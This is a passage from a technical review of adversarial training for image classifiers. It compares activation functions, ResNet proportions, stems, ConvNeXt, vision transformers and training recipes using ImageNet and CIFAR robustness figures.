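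The 33.0% baseline also exaggerates SiLU's advantage, because other training recipes make ReLU networks more robust. Peng and colleagues list a ReLU ResNet-50 from another group that reached 39.0% against 50-step PGD, close to the ReLU ResNet-152 above, but its clean accuracy was only 63.9%. The SiLU network reached 41.9% against the same attack, just 2.9 points higher, with 69.7% clean accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' own 15-epoch, one-step training, SiLU added 3.5 points of robustness. Smooth activations helped ImageNet ResNets in each of these comparisons, but 9.3 points is at the high end of the gains.

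### The exceptions on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, some smooth functions do worse than ReLU. When Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points, and GELU, another rounded version of ReLU, beat it by 0.7. SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their training errors were also higher, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so these networks had trouble fitting even the training data.

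*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the opposite for SiLU on the same dataset. SiLU was the best function tested, though by only about one point, and the order of the others changed when extra unlabelled images were added. Differences in training may explain such conflicts. *Robust Principles* discusses a CIFAR study by Huang and colleagues in which smooth functions beat ReLU only when weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, was not applied to the scale and shift values in batch normalisation.

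Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed that robustness depends on how sharply the activation function bends. They measured this by the function's largest second derivative, which is infinite for ReLU, 0.5 for SiLU and α/4 for parametric softplus. When they trained networks with a family of functions whose bend they could adjust, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked when this value was between 4 and 10. ResNet-18 reached 54.8% under AutoAttack with a tuned function, compared with 51.4% with ReLU, 51.7% with GELU, 48.1% with SiLU and 43.1% with ELU. They suggested that too gentle a bend leaves the network nearly linear, while too sharp a bend makes the loss change abruptly as the weights change.

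This fits SiLU's poor results on CIFAR-10, but the largest second derivative can't be the whole explanation, because ELU's is twice SiLU's and ELU did worse. The ImageNet results also don't fit the rule. Parametric softplus with α = 10 has a largest second derivative of 2.5, closer to the recommended range than SiLU's 0.5, yet SiLU was 3.6 points more robust. Yu and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and they trained each setting only once.

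ReLU performed best of eleven activation functions in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), but that comparison used only a weak one-step attack.

### Depth, width and the parameter count

ResNet-50 has four stages, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Searching at a fixed parameter count, Peng and colleagues found that depth should increase over the first three stages and drop sharply in the last. Their best arrangement was 5, 8, 13 and 1. With the widths unchanged, it raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 30.4% to 33.3%, and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.4%.

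The new network has the same number of parameters as ResNet-50 but needs roughly 70% more compute per image. Each new stage in ResNet-50 doubles the number of channels and halves the height and width, so a block takes about the same compute in every stage but has about four times as many parameters as a block one stage earlier. Removing two blocks from the last stage therefore frees enough parameters to add 13 blocks to the earlier stages, which raises the total from 16 to 27. Some of the gain from the new design thus comes from added depth and the compute it requires.

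*Robust Principles* turned the finding into a rule for networks with any number of stages, using a width-to-depth ratio *r*:

$$r=\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{w_1}{d_1}+\frac{w_2}{d_2}+\cdots+\frac{w_{n-1}}{d_{n-1}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of stages, *d*ᵢ is the number of blocks in stage *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the number of channels in that stage's 3 by 3 convolutions. The formula leaves out the last stage because shrinking it improves robustness. For ResNet-50, the width-to-depth ratios in the first three stages are 64/3, 128/4 and 256/6, which average 32. Among randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, the most accurate tenth at each attack radius shared a range of 7.5 to 13.5 for this average. Robust ResNets should therefore be much deeper and narrower than standard ones.

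The best proportions also depend on size. When Peng and colleagues enlarged their 26-million-parameter network to 46 million, extra depth helped more than extra width or larger filters. From 46 to 104 million, extra width worked better, and making the network deeper and narrower at that size lowered its robustness.

### Stems and blocks

The experiments on resolution showed that ResNet-50 becomes more robust when one of the early reductions in resolution is delayed. *Robust Principles* compared a stem with this delay to the patch-based stem used in transformers and ConvNeXt. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, ResNet-50 reached 31.7% robust accuracy, compared with 30.6% for its original stem and 33.1% for the stem with the delayed reduction. Making the patches overlap, by moving the window three, two or one pixels at a time instead of four, raised robust accuracy to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2% respectively.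 Smaller steps also preserve more resolution, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from overlap. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and added a negligible number of parameters.

The most disputed change inside the blocks is squeeze-and-excitation. This small add-on averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through two small layers, and uses the output to strengthen some channels and weaken others. In *Robust Principles*, it raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 2.1 points and its clean accuracy by 1.8. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *EasyRobust* that it improved only clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it lowered robust accuracy from 34.9% to 33.6% in ResNet-50 and from 41.0% to 37.2% in ResNet-101.

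The results may differ partly because of how much the two layers in squeeze-and-excitation compress the channel averages. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Principles* found that squeeze-and-excitation helped with compression up to 16-fold and hurt at 32-fold or more. The tests also differ, since *Robust Principles* used one-step training and a ten-step attack to get its ImageNet figure for this change. Mao and colleagues' AutoAttack results are stronger evidence on robustness, and given those results, the value of squeeze-and-excitation is uncertain.

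### Whether the gains add up

*Robust Principles* applied its changes to ResNet-50 one after another and trained each version three times. The table shows each change's gain in robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, in points, both alone and when added to the changes above it.

| Change | Alone | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower proportions | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Stem: delayed reduction; 96 channels | 2.5; 1.5 | 1.0 (both) |
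| Squeeze-and-excitation | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| SiLU | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Total | 12.8 | 9.1 |

Combined, the changes produced about 70% of the sum of their separate gains. The gain from the stem shrank the most, perhaps because the new proportions had already moved computation to the higher-resolution stages. The gain from SiLU barely shrank, which suggests that SiLU solves a different problem from the other changes. The standard deviations were at most about 0.3 points, so even the smallest gain in the sequence is probably real.

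Some changes that help separately can do worse when combined, so the network has to be tested as a whole. Peng and colleagues found three changes to the widths that each improved robust accuracy, to between 31.3% and 32.1%, but combining them gave only 31.0%. SiLU helped in the main blocks and in the squeeze-and-excitation layers separately, but using it in both was 1.2 points worse than using it in the main blocks alone.

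### Clean and robust accuracy at matched parameter counts

The final comparison used full multi-step adversarial training and AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.9 | 35.0 |
| Redesigned | 26 | 70.2 | 44.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 67.1 | 39.8 |
| Redesigned | 46 | 71.9 | 46.3 |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 127 | 69.3 | 42.0 |
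| Redesigned | 104 | 73.4 | 48.9 |

Redesigning ResNet-50 added 9.2 points of robust accuracy and 6.3 of clean accuracy. Moving from ResNet-50 to WideResNet-101-2, which has nearly five times as many parameters, added 7.0 and 5.4. This comparison is the best evidence for design over size, because robustness was measured with AutoAttack and both accuracies improved. However, Peng and colleagues and *Robust Principles* report identical figures for the three redesigned networks, so they count as one set of results. Size still helped after the redesign, as quadrupling the parameters added another 4.8 points of robust accuracy.

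The clean-accuracy penalty may not have shrunk, because the redesign probably also helps the same architecture under standard training. Squeeze-and-excitation, for example, improves normally trained networks too. *NERO-Net* (2026) raises a related objection, that it is hard to isolate the architecture's own contribution in studies of adversarially trained networks.

### Other datasets and families

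On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same principles usually raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one to three points, and by less as networks and datasets grew. With a million generated training images, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points for a WideResNet of 37 million parameters and 1.3 for one of 267 million. With 50 million generated images, the larger network gained only 0.4 points, from 70.7% to 71.1%. If ImageNet behaves the same way, good design will help most when networks are small and data is limited. In the ImageNet results so far, the gain is smaller above 26 million parameters but does not shrink further from 46 to 104 million.

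EfficientNet-B0 also supports the broader claim that better design can replace parameters. It combines SiLU with squeeze-and-excitation and has about a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters. In Mao and colleagues' tests it matched ResNet-50's robust accuracy (35.1% against 34.9%), but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

Individual rules transfer less well. In *Robust Principles*, reducing the activations in each ResNet block from three to one lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to an average of 24.8%. Yet ConvNeXt, which has one activation per block, is among the most robust designs when trained with a suitable recipe. With the one-step recipe that Peng and colleagues used to choose their components, ConvNeXt-T reached 10.5%. They attribute this to differences in the optimiser, learning rate and data augmentation, so results from that recipe can be used to compare ResNets with each other but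 not to rank them against ConvNeXts or transformers.

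## ConvNeXt and vision transformers under adversarial training

Differences in training recipe also complicate comparisons between vision transformers and convolutional networks. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about which is more robust, and have often reached new answers by training one of them differently.

### How the designs differ

After the stem, each of these networks has a grid of positions with a list of channels at each position. The designs differ in how fine the grid is, whether it shrinks in later layers, and how information moves between positions.

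An ordinary convolution, as in a ResNet, mixes neighbouring positions and all channels in a single step. ConvNeXt first uses a depthwise convolution, which moves information between positions by applying a separate filter to each channel, and then uses other layers to mix the channels at each position. ViT moves information between positions with attention instead of convolution.

Swin, the transformer ConvNeXt was modelled on, lowers its resolution in stages and applies attention only within small windows of the grid. XCiT is closer to ViT, but its attention compares channels instead of positions, and depthwise convolutions in each block carry information between neighbouring patches. Isotropic ConvNeXt has ViT's coarse, constant grid but uses depthwise convolution instead of attention, which makes it useful for separating the effect of attention from that of the stages.

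| Design | Grid after the stem | Later resolution | Mixing between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 56 × 56 | Falls in stages | Ordinary convolution |
| ConvNeXt | 56 × 56 | Falls in stages | Depthwise convolution |
| Swin | 56 × 56 | Falls in stages | Attention within windows |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | 14 × 14 | Constant | Depthwise convolution |
| ViT | 14 × 14 | Constant | Attention |
| XCiT | 14 × 14 | Constant | Depthwise convolution |

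The designs also differ in normalisation. ResNets use batch normalisation, while ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals from each image using that image alone. Layer normalisation avoids averaging across clean and adversarial images, but it doesn't make training one network on both any easier. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and its robust accuracy fell almost to zero with either kind of normalisation. Giving the normalisation layers separate learned scales and offsets for clean and adversarial images prevented the collapse in both cases.

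### ResNet-50 against a small transformer

Early studies reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies had compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, which has more than three times as many parameters, and had trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT-S with a training recipe that works without extra data. Both networks reached about 77% clean accuracy after 100 epochs of normal training. At a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, DeiT-S had 22.1% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At 4/255, both normally trained networks fell to zero.

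Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255 with one attack step per update. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S reached 35.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, the activation function that DeiT-S uses, closed this gap by raising ResNet-50 to 35.5%. Its clean accuracy was then slightly higher than the transformer's (67.4% against 66.5%).

The training was less closely matched than this result suggests. Both networks were trained for the same number of epochs against the same attack, but each kept its own optimiser and data augmentation because swapping them failed. With the ResNet recipe, DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD. With the transformer's optimiser, ResNet-50's training collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that the two families can be equally robust when each is trained with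 a recipe that works for it. The 26.4% figure for ReLU is also low. Singh and colleagues list a ReLU ResNet-50 that another group trained with three attack steps and that reached 33.2%, about two points below DeiT-S.

### A recipe that reversed the ranking

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) argued that transformers had performed poorly in adversarial training because the recipes did not suit them. With the heavy data augmentation that transformers usually need in normal training, XCiT-S reached only 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below the GELU ResNet-50. Switching to light augmentation, stronger weight decay and an attack radius that grew over the first ten epochs raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 41.8% and its clean accuracy from 71.7% to 72.3%.

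The new recipe also changed how the transformers ranked in robustness. XCiT-S was 4 points less robust than DeiT-S with the heavy recipe but 3.9 points more robust with the light one. Anyone who had tried only the heavy recipe would have concluded that XCiT's changes to ViT hurt robustness.

The most robust small network in Debenedetti and colleagues' comparison was convolutional, although they had set out to improve transformers. This network, ConvNeXt-T, failed to train with the heavy recipe but reached 44.4% with the light one, 2.7 points more than XCiT-S at about the same size and compute. PoolFormer-M12, which keeps the layout of a transformer but replaces attention with averaging, reached 34.7%.

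They also checked whether XCiT was robust or only appeared so because its gradients misled the attack. Its robust accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation radius grew and was near zero at 16/255, as one would expect if the attack was working. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled the model on none of the images that had withstood the gradient-based attacks.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt, one change at a time

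Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, looked for the source of ConvNeXt's advantage by turning a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T in steps. They gave every version the same short training, which was normal training followed by 16 epochs against a one-step attack. They tested each version on 1,000 images at the usual l-infinity radius of 4/255, and also against an attack not used in training.

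This unseen attack limits the l2 norm, or Euclidean length, of the change to 2, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An l-infinity attack that shifts every colour value by 4/255 makes a change with an l2 norm of about 6.1. The l2 attack is limited to a smaller total change but can concentrate it in a few values, for example by moving four colour values from 0 to 1. Accuracies in the table are in per cent.

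| Version | Clean | Robust, l-infinity | Robust, l2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| Patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Wider depthwise convolutions | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| All three changes | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

In the ResNet, GELU alone raised l-infinity robustness by 1.5 points and the patch stem alone lowered it by 0.7, but together they raised it by 5.3. Adding depthwise convolutions as well brought the gain to 6.9 of the 9.8 points that separate the ResNet from ConvNeXt-T, all without attention.

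The advantage persisted in 100-epoch training. The ResNet with all three changes reached 44.0%, compared with 36.7% for a GELU ResNet-50 and 46.2% for ConvNeXt-T. It also beat Debenedetti's XCiT-S, which reached 41.7% on the same test. However, the modified ResNet had an advantage in training, because Croce and Hein needed three attack steps to keep it stable but used only two for the GELU ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T.

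Among the remaining steps towards ConvNeXt, making each block widest in the middle lowered robustness by 2.2 points, and removing some activations and normalisation layers lowered it by another 1.8. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation then added 2.5. Differences this small are uncertain with 1,000 test images, but *Robust Principles* also found that ResNets lose robustness when they have fewer activations.

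### The convolutional stem

In ConvNeXt and ViT, a patch stem processes each patch separately in one step. In ViT-S, it multiplies the 768 colour values in a 16 by 16 patch by learned weights to produce a token of 384 numbers. The main blocks are the first layers to combine information from different patches.

Singh and colleagues replaced this with a stem that reaches the same grid gradually, a design that other researchers had introduced to make normal training of ViTs more stable. For ViT-S it has four layers of 3 by 3 filters. Each filter moves two positions at a time, so every layer halves the height and width:

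1. The first layer turns the 224 by 224 image into a 112 by 112 grid with 48 channels.
2. The second produces a 56 by 56 grid with 96 channels.
3. The third produces a 28 by 28 grid with 192 channels.
4. The fourth produces a 14 by 14 grid with 384 channels, the same 196 tokens that the patch stem would have supplied.

Layer normalisation and GELU follow each layer. Because neighbouring filters overlap, each token also contains some information from just outside its own patch.

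ConvNeXt starts from a finer grid, so Singh and colleagues gave it a shorter stem, with two such layers that take the grid from 224 to 112 and then to 56. For ConvNeXt-B they added a third layer that leaves the resolution unchanged. The new stem adds 2.9% to ConvNeXt-T's compute and 0.1% to its parameters. ViT-S needs more layers, which add 8.1% to its compute and 3.3% to its parameters.

They first tested the stem with basic training: 50 epochs from random weights, with two attack steps and only random cropping as augmentation. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, first with the patch stem and then with the convolutional stem. It includes a second unseen attack, which limits the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to 75.

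| Network | l-infinity | l2 (unseen) | l1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 → 37.6 | 28.9 → 40.2 | 8.8 → 18.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 → 33.5 | 20.8 → 40.0 | 4.0 → 23.8 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 → 34.4 | 35.5 → 39.2 | 15.1 → 20.4 |

ConvNeXt-T gained 0.5 points on the attack used in training, which is within sampling error, and 11.3 points on the l2 attack, which is very large for such a small change. The two networks with coarse grids gained on all three attacks.

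The patch-stem results also suggest that attention makes little difference to robustness against the trained attack. Isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT have the same grid and similar size, and they were equally robust, although only ViT uses attention. ConvNeXt-T was more than five points ahead of both. The same pattern appeared after a much stronger 300-epoch recipe, where ConvNeXt-T reached 48.6%, isotropic ConvNeXt 44.2% and ViT 44.0%. ConvNeXt-T's lead therefore seems to come from its finer initial grid and its stages, but the experiment can't separate their effects because ConvNeXt-T has both.

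With the convolutional stem, the 300-epoch results were 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T, 48.1% for ViT-S and 45.9% for isotropic ConvNeXt. The stem removed most of ViT's disadvantage, and attention now outperformed depthwise convolution on the same grid.

### Why the stem helps

In 50-epoch runs that started from pretrained networks, giving ViT-S a four-layer stem raised l-infinity robustness from 39.2% to 43.3% and l2 robustness from 37.4% to 46.3%. Singh and colleagues then tried a four-layer stem whose first two layers did all the downsampling, each by a factor of four. It kept nearly all of the l2 gain, at 45.8%, but lost the l-infinity gain, at 39.3%. Gradual downsampling therefore seems to matter for robustness to l-infinity attacks, which the networks were trained against, but not for robustness to the unseen l2 attacks.

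In ConvNeXt-T, the size of the first filters mattered more. Reducing them from 7 by 7 to 5 by 5 and then to 3 by 3 raised l2 robustness from 38.8% to 44.2% and then to 47.8%. Robustness to the attack used in training fell from 47.6% to 46.2%, but it was very similar across these filter sizes when the networks had enough normal training first.

Croce and Hein had proposed an explanation for the related finding that a patch stem more than doubles ResNet-50's l2 robustness. For a list of *d* numbers,

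$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

so the two ways of measuring a change agree more closely when *d* is small. The square root is about 388 for a whole image but only about 7 for the 48 colour values in a 4 by 4 patch. If a patch stem in effect divides the problem into small separate ones, training against one norm should also help against the other.

The later results fit this conjecture poorly. The convolutional stem removes the separation between patches, yet it raised l2 robustness further. Filter size doesn't fully explain the results either, because ViT-S, with 16 by 16 pixel patches, was more robust to the l2 attack than ConvNeXt-T, with 4 by 4 pixel patches. Singh and colleagues leave the cause open.

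The stem's benefit shrinks as networks grow. In 50-epoch runs with pretraining and heavy augmentation, it added 9.7 points of l2 robustness to ConvNeXt-T, 7.0 to ConvNeXt-S and 1.5 to ConvNeXt-B. The gain for ViT fell from 9.8 points in ViT-S to 2.2 in ViT-B. Against the attack used in training, the stem added 2.6 points to ViT-B but 0.1 or less to ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B. As with SiLU in ResNets, making a small network larger provides some of the same improvement as a better design.

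InternImage, a newer convolutional network whose filters can change shape to fit the image, already has a convolutional stem. When Singh and colleagues replaced this with a patch stem in the smallest version, l-infinity robustness stayed at 47.0% and l2 robustness fell from 48.5% to 47.2%. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 47.5% l-infinity and 47.8% l2 robustness in a run of the same length, so the more flexible filters made little difference to robustness.

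### Swin, ConvNeXt and ViT in larger versions

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained larger versions of several model families with three attack steps in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. On 1,000 test images under AutoAttack, Swin was more accurate than ConvNeXt at every size, with 55.6% against 54.3% for S, 57.3% against 56.8% for B, and 62.3% against 60.1% for L. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. When Singh and colleagues retested the two B models on the 5,000 RobustBench images, the difference was 0.3 points.

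Liu and colleagues give two explanations for such results. They credit Swin's success to its combination of stages and attention. But because ConvNeXt came so close, they also conclude that the most important factors are features shared by modern designs: patches at the input, larger filters, and fewer activations and normalisation layers. This second explanation does not easily account for ViT-B, which also cuts its input into patches but reached only 49.7%, 7.1 points below ConvNeXt-B. Croce and Hein's experiment also counts against the benefit of fewer activations. Stages better explain the order of these three families, since only ViT lacks them.

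The next table compares the families at l-infinity radius 4/255, using AutoAttack on the RobustBench images. "CS" marks a convolutional stem in place of the usual patch stem, and the last column shows robustness to the unseen l2 attack. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs (attack steps) | Clean | Robust | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, GELU | 25 | 100 (1) | 67.4 | 35.5 | 18.2 |
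| XCiT-S | 26 | 110 (1) | 72.3 | 41.8 | 46.2 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 300 (2) | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| ViT-S, CS | 23 | 300 (2) | 72.6 | 48.1 | 50.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 300 (2) | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, CS | 29 | 300 (2) | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S, CS | 50 | 50 (2) | 74.1 | 52.4 | 50.9 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69 | 100 (3) | 68.8 | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| XCiT-L | 104 | 110 (2) | 73.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
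| ViT-B, CS | 87 | 250 (2) | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CS | 89 | 250 (2) | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 300 (3) | 76.0 | 55.8 | 44.7 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 300 (3) | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 |

### Families at equal size

Among networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, robust accuracy ranges from 35.5% to 49.5%. Part of this range comes from training compute, since the small ViTs and ConvNeXts had more than four times as much as ResNet-50 and XCiT-S. At around 90 million parameters, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin all had long training, and they are within 1.5 points of one another in robust accuracy and within half a point in clean accuracy.

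The gap between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B depends heavily on how researchers build and train them. It was 7.1 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 4.3 points in Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs. Singh and colleagues reduced it to 1.8 points by giving both networks convolutional stems, and to 1.5 points by training those versions for 250 epochs.

Results for the same architecture can vary widely with the training recipe. ViT-B, with the same patch stem and about 87 million parameters each time, reached 43.0% when trained by Mao and colleagues, 50.0% in Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch run and 53.5% when trained by Rebuffi and colleagues. This range of more than ten points exceeds every gap between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. Swin-B likewise reached 48.1% with Mao and colleagues' training and 56.2% with Liu and colleagues'.

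Redesigned ResNets can also compete with some transformers. In *Robust Principles*, a 26-million-parameter ResNet reached 44.1% robust accuracy, higher than XCiT-S, and a 104-million-parameter version reached 48.9%, higher than XCiT-L. However, the ResNets trained with three attack steps, and both XCiTs had higher clean accuracy.

These results all use images of 224 by 224 pixels. Singh and colleagues trained their networks at this resolution but found them most robust when tested at 256 or 288, even though larger images give the attacker more values to change. At 256, ConvNeXt-B with the convolutional stem rose to 76.9% clean and 57.3% robust accuracy, while ViT-B rose to 76.6% and 55.8%. The higher resolution helped both families by about the same amount, so ConvNeXt stayed ahead.

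### Growth within a family

Robust accuracy rose with model size in every family. Going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, both with convolutional stems and long training, tripled the parameters and added 6.7 points of robust accuracy and 3.2 of clean accuracy. Going from ViT-S to ViT-B nearly quadrupled the parameters and added 6.6 and 3.7 points, respectively. Quadrupling XCiT's parameters added 5.8 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 of clean accuracy, and XCiT-L needed a second attack step to achieve these gains. With one step, its robust accuracy was 43.8%, below the 45.2% of the smaller XCiT-M.

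It is less clear whether the gains shrink as models grow. In Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs with patch stems, ConvNeXt rose from 46.5% to 52.3% between T and S but only to 54.3% in B, although each step multiplied the parameters by about 1.8. Liu and colleagues trained for longer, and their ConvNeXt gained 2.5 points from S to B and 3.3 from B to L, or roughly three points per doubling of parameters in both cases. Larger networks may need more than 50 epochs to benefit from their size.

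Larger size also can't make up for an older design at this scale. ConvNeXt-T was 11 points more robust than Wide-ResNet-50-2, which has more than twice as many parameters, though ConvNeXt-T also trained for longer. Liu and colleagues trained both ResNet-152 and the smaller ConvNeXt-S, and ResNet-152 reached 46.7%, 7.6 points less than ConvNeXt-S. That comparison is also imperfect. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, their ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule and with a different optimiser than the newer designs, and ResNet-152 may have been too.

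Researchers still use these networks as strong robust classifiers. *RobustBlack* (2024) used the B and L versions of Swin and ConvNeXt as defences, along with an ensemble of Swin-L and ConvNeXtV2-L that improved on both the robust and the clean accuracy of earlier models. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used Liu and colleagues' ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and confirmed their accuracies on the original 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L each have nearly 200 million parameters and ViT-B has 87 million, so the gap of more than ten points between ViT-B and the two larger models reflects both size and design.

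### Attacks outside the training

ConvNeXt is more robust than ViT to the attack used in training but less robust to unseen attacks. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of training, ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points more robust to the l-infinity attack used in training, while ViT-B was 7.2 points more robust to the unseen l2 attack and 8.7 points more robust to the unseen l1 attack (32.1% compared with 23.3%). Singh and colleagues therefore named no overall winner. Swin-B's results on the unseen attacks were close to ConvNeXt-B's, even though Swin, like ViT, uses attention.

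Robustness to one attack can be a poor guide to robustness to another. XCiT-S was nearly seven points less robust than the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T against the attack used in training, but eight points more robust against the l2 attack. ResNets did worst on this second attack. Bai and colleagues' GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were equally robust to the attack used in training, but Croce and Hein found that DeiT-S reached 40.1% accuracy against the l2 attack and ResNet-50 only 15.6%.

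Croce and Hein also tested attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. When the attacker could alter any 100 pixels, robust accuracy was 24.5% for DeiT-S, 16.4% for ConvNeXt-T and 5.7% for ResNet-50. When the attacker could replace a square of 16 by 16 pixels, it was about 22% for both ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S and 14.5% for ResNet-50.

ViT's advantage against unseen attacks may come from its coarse, constant grid rather than from attention. After 300 epochs with convolutional stems, ViT-S reached 50.4% against the l2 attack and 26.7% against the l1 attack. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which also has a coarse, constant grid but no attention, reached 49.2% and 27.9%, and ConvNeXt-T reached 48.4% and 24.5%. The two networks with the coarse, constant grid were the best on both unseen attacks. Swin, which has attention but a finer grid and stages, fits the same pattern. The finer grid and stages that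 seem to help ConvNeXt against the trained attack may therefore make it weaker against others.

Smaller parts of the design can also raise robustness to one type of attack while lowering it to another. Layer Scale, which multiplies the output of each block by learned factors, raised ConvNeXt-T's l-infinity robustness from 36.5% to 37.9% in Croce and Hein's short runs but lowered its l2 robustness from 36.7% to 29.5%. Researchers who choose components only by their AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 would keep Layer Scale and miss the drop in l2 robustness.

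## The case for more training compute: initialisation, augmentation, schedule length and attack steps

The training recipe can matter even more than the earlier Swin-B results suggested. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, by Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), Swin-B reached 38.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, more than 17 points below Liu and colleagues' version. That gap is wider than the 14 points between the best and worst small networks in the comparison of families. Some of the gain credited to new architectures may therefore come from their training recipes.

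### What each part of the recipe adds

Singh and colleagues measured this by improving a basic recipe in stages. The basic version was the 50-epoch training from random weights that they had used to test the stem. They then made three changes, keeping each one as they added the next:

1. They started from a network that had already been trained normally on ImageNet-1k.
2. They added heavy augmentation, which distorts images at random, blends pairs of images, pastes part of one image into another and erases patches.
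3. They trained for 300 epochs instead of 50.

The table shows the results for the versions with a convolutional stem, in per cent.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.2 | 37.6 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| + normally trained start | 69.1 | 42.2 | 71.2 | 44.3 |
| + heavy augmentation | 69.1 | 47.5 | 69.9 | 44.0 |
| + 300 epochs | 72.7 | 49.5 | 72.6 | 48.1 |

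The full recipe raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 11.9 points and its clean accuracy by 8.5. For ViT-S, the gains were 13.7 and 9.8 points. Under the basic recipe, the stem added only 0.5 points of robust accuracy to ConvNeXt-T and 2.6 to ViT-S.

Which of the two networks is more robust also depends on the recipe. ConvNeXt-T leads the transformer by 3.2 points with the basic recipe, trails it by 2.1 after the change of starting weights, and leads by 3.5 after heavy augmentation.

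ConvNeXt's lead over older networks depends on the recipe too. With its usual patch stem and the basic recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 37.1%, only 1.6 points above the GELU ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues had trained with a similar amount of compute. With the full recipe, it was 13.1 points above the same ResNet. The recipe explains only part of this lead, because ConvNeXt-T was still 9.5 points ahead when Croce and Hein trained both designs for 100 epochs with two attack steps. ConvNeXt probably gains more from a good recipe than ResNet-50 does, and if so, the lead can't be split neatly into separate contributions from recipe and design.

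### Why heavy augmentation needs a trained start

Heavy augmentation can stop a randomly initialised network from learning at all. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T this way, it ended at 0.08% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, and Singh and colleagues' attempt also failed. The network has to learn to distinguish the classes while the attack pushes every image towards a wrong answer. Augmentation makes those images even harder to classify, and the network may never learn features that reduce the loss.

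A normally trained network already has useful features and a low loss on clean images. Singh and colleagues found that this helps considerably in the first stages of adversarial training. Normal training of their ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S had also included heavily augmented images, so adversarial training added only the attack.

Mo and colleagues saw the same difficulty on CIFAR-10 with light augmentation. From random weights, ViT-B reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images, so it was underfitting. Starting from normally trained weights improved AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average. Even then, ViT-B stayed at chance level unless they clipped the gradients, which exploded at the start of training.

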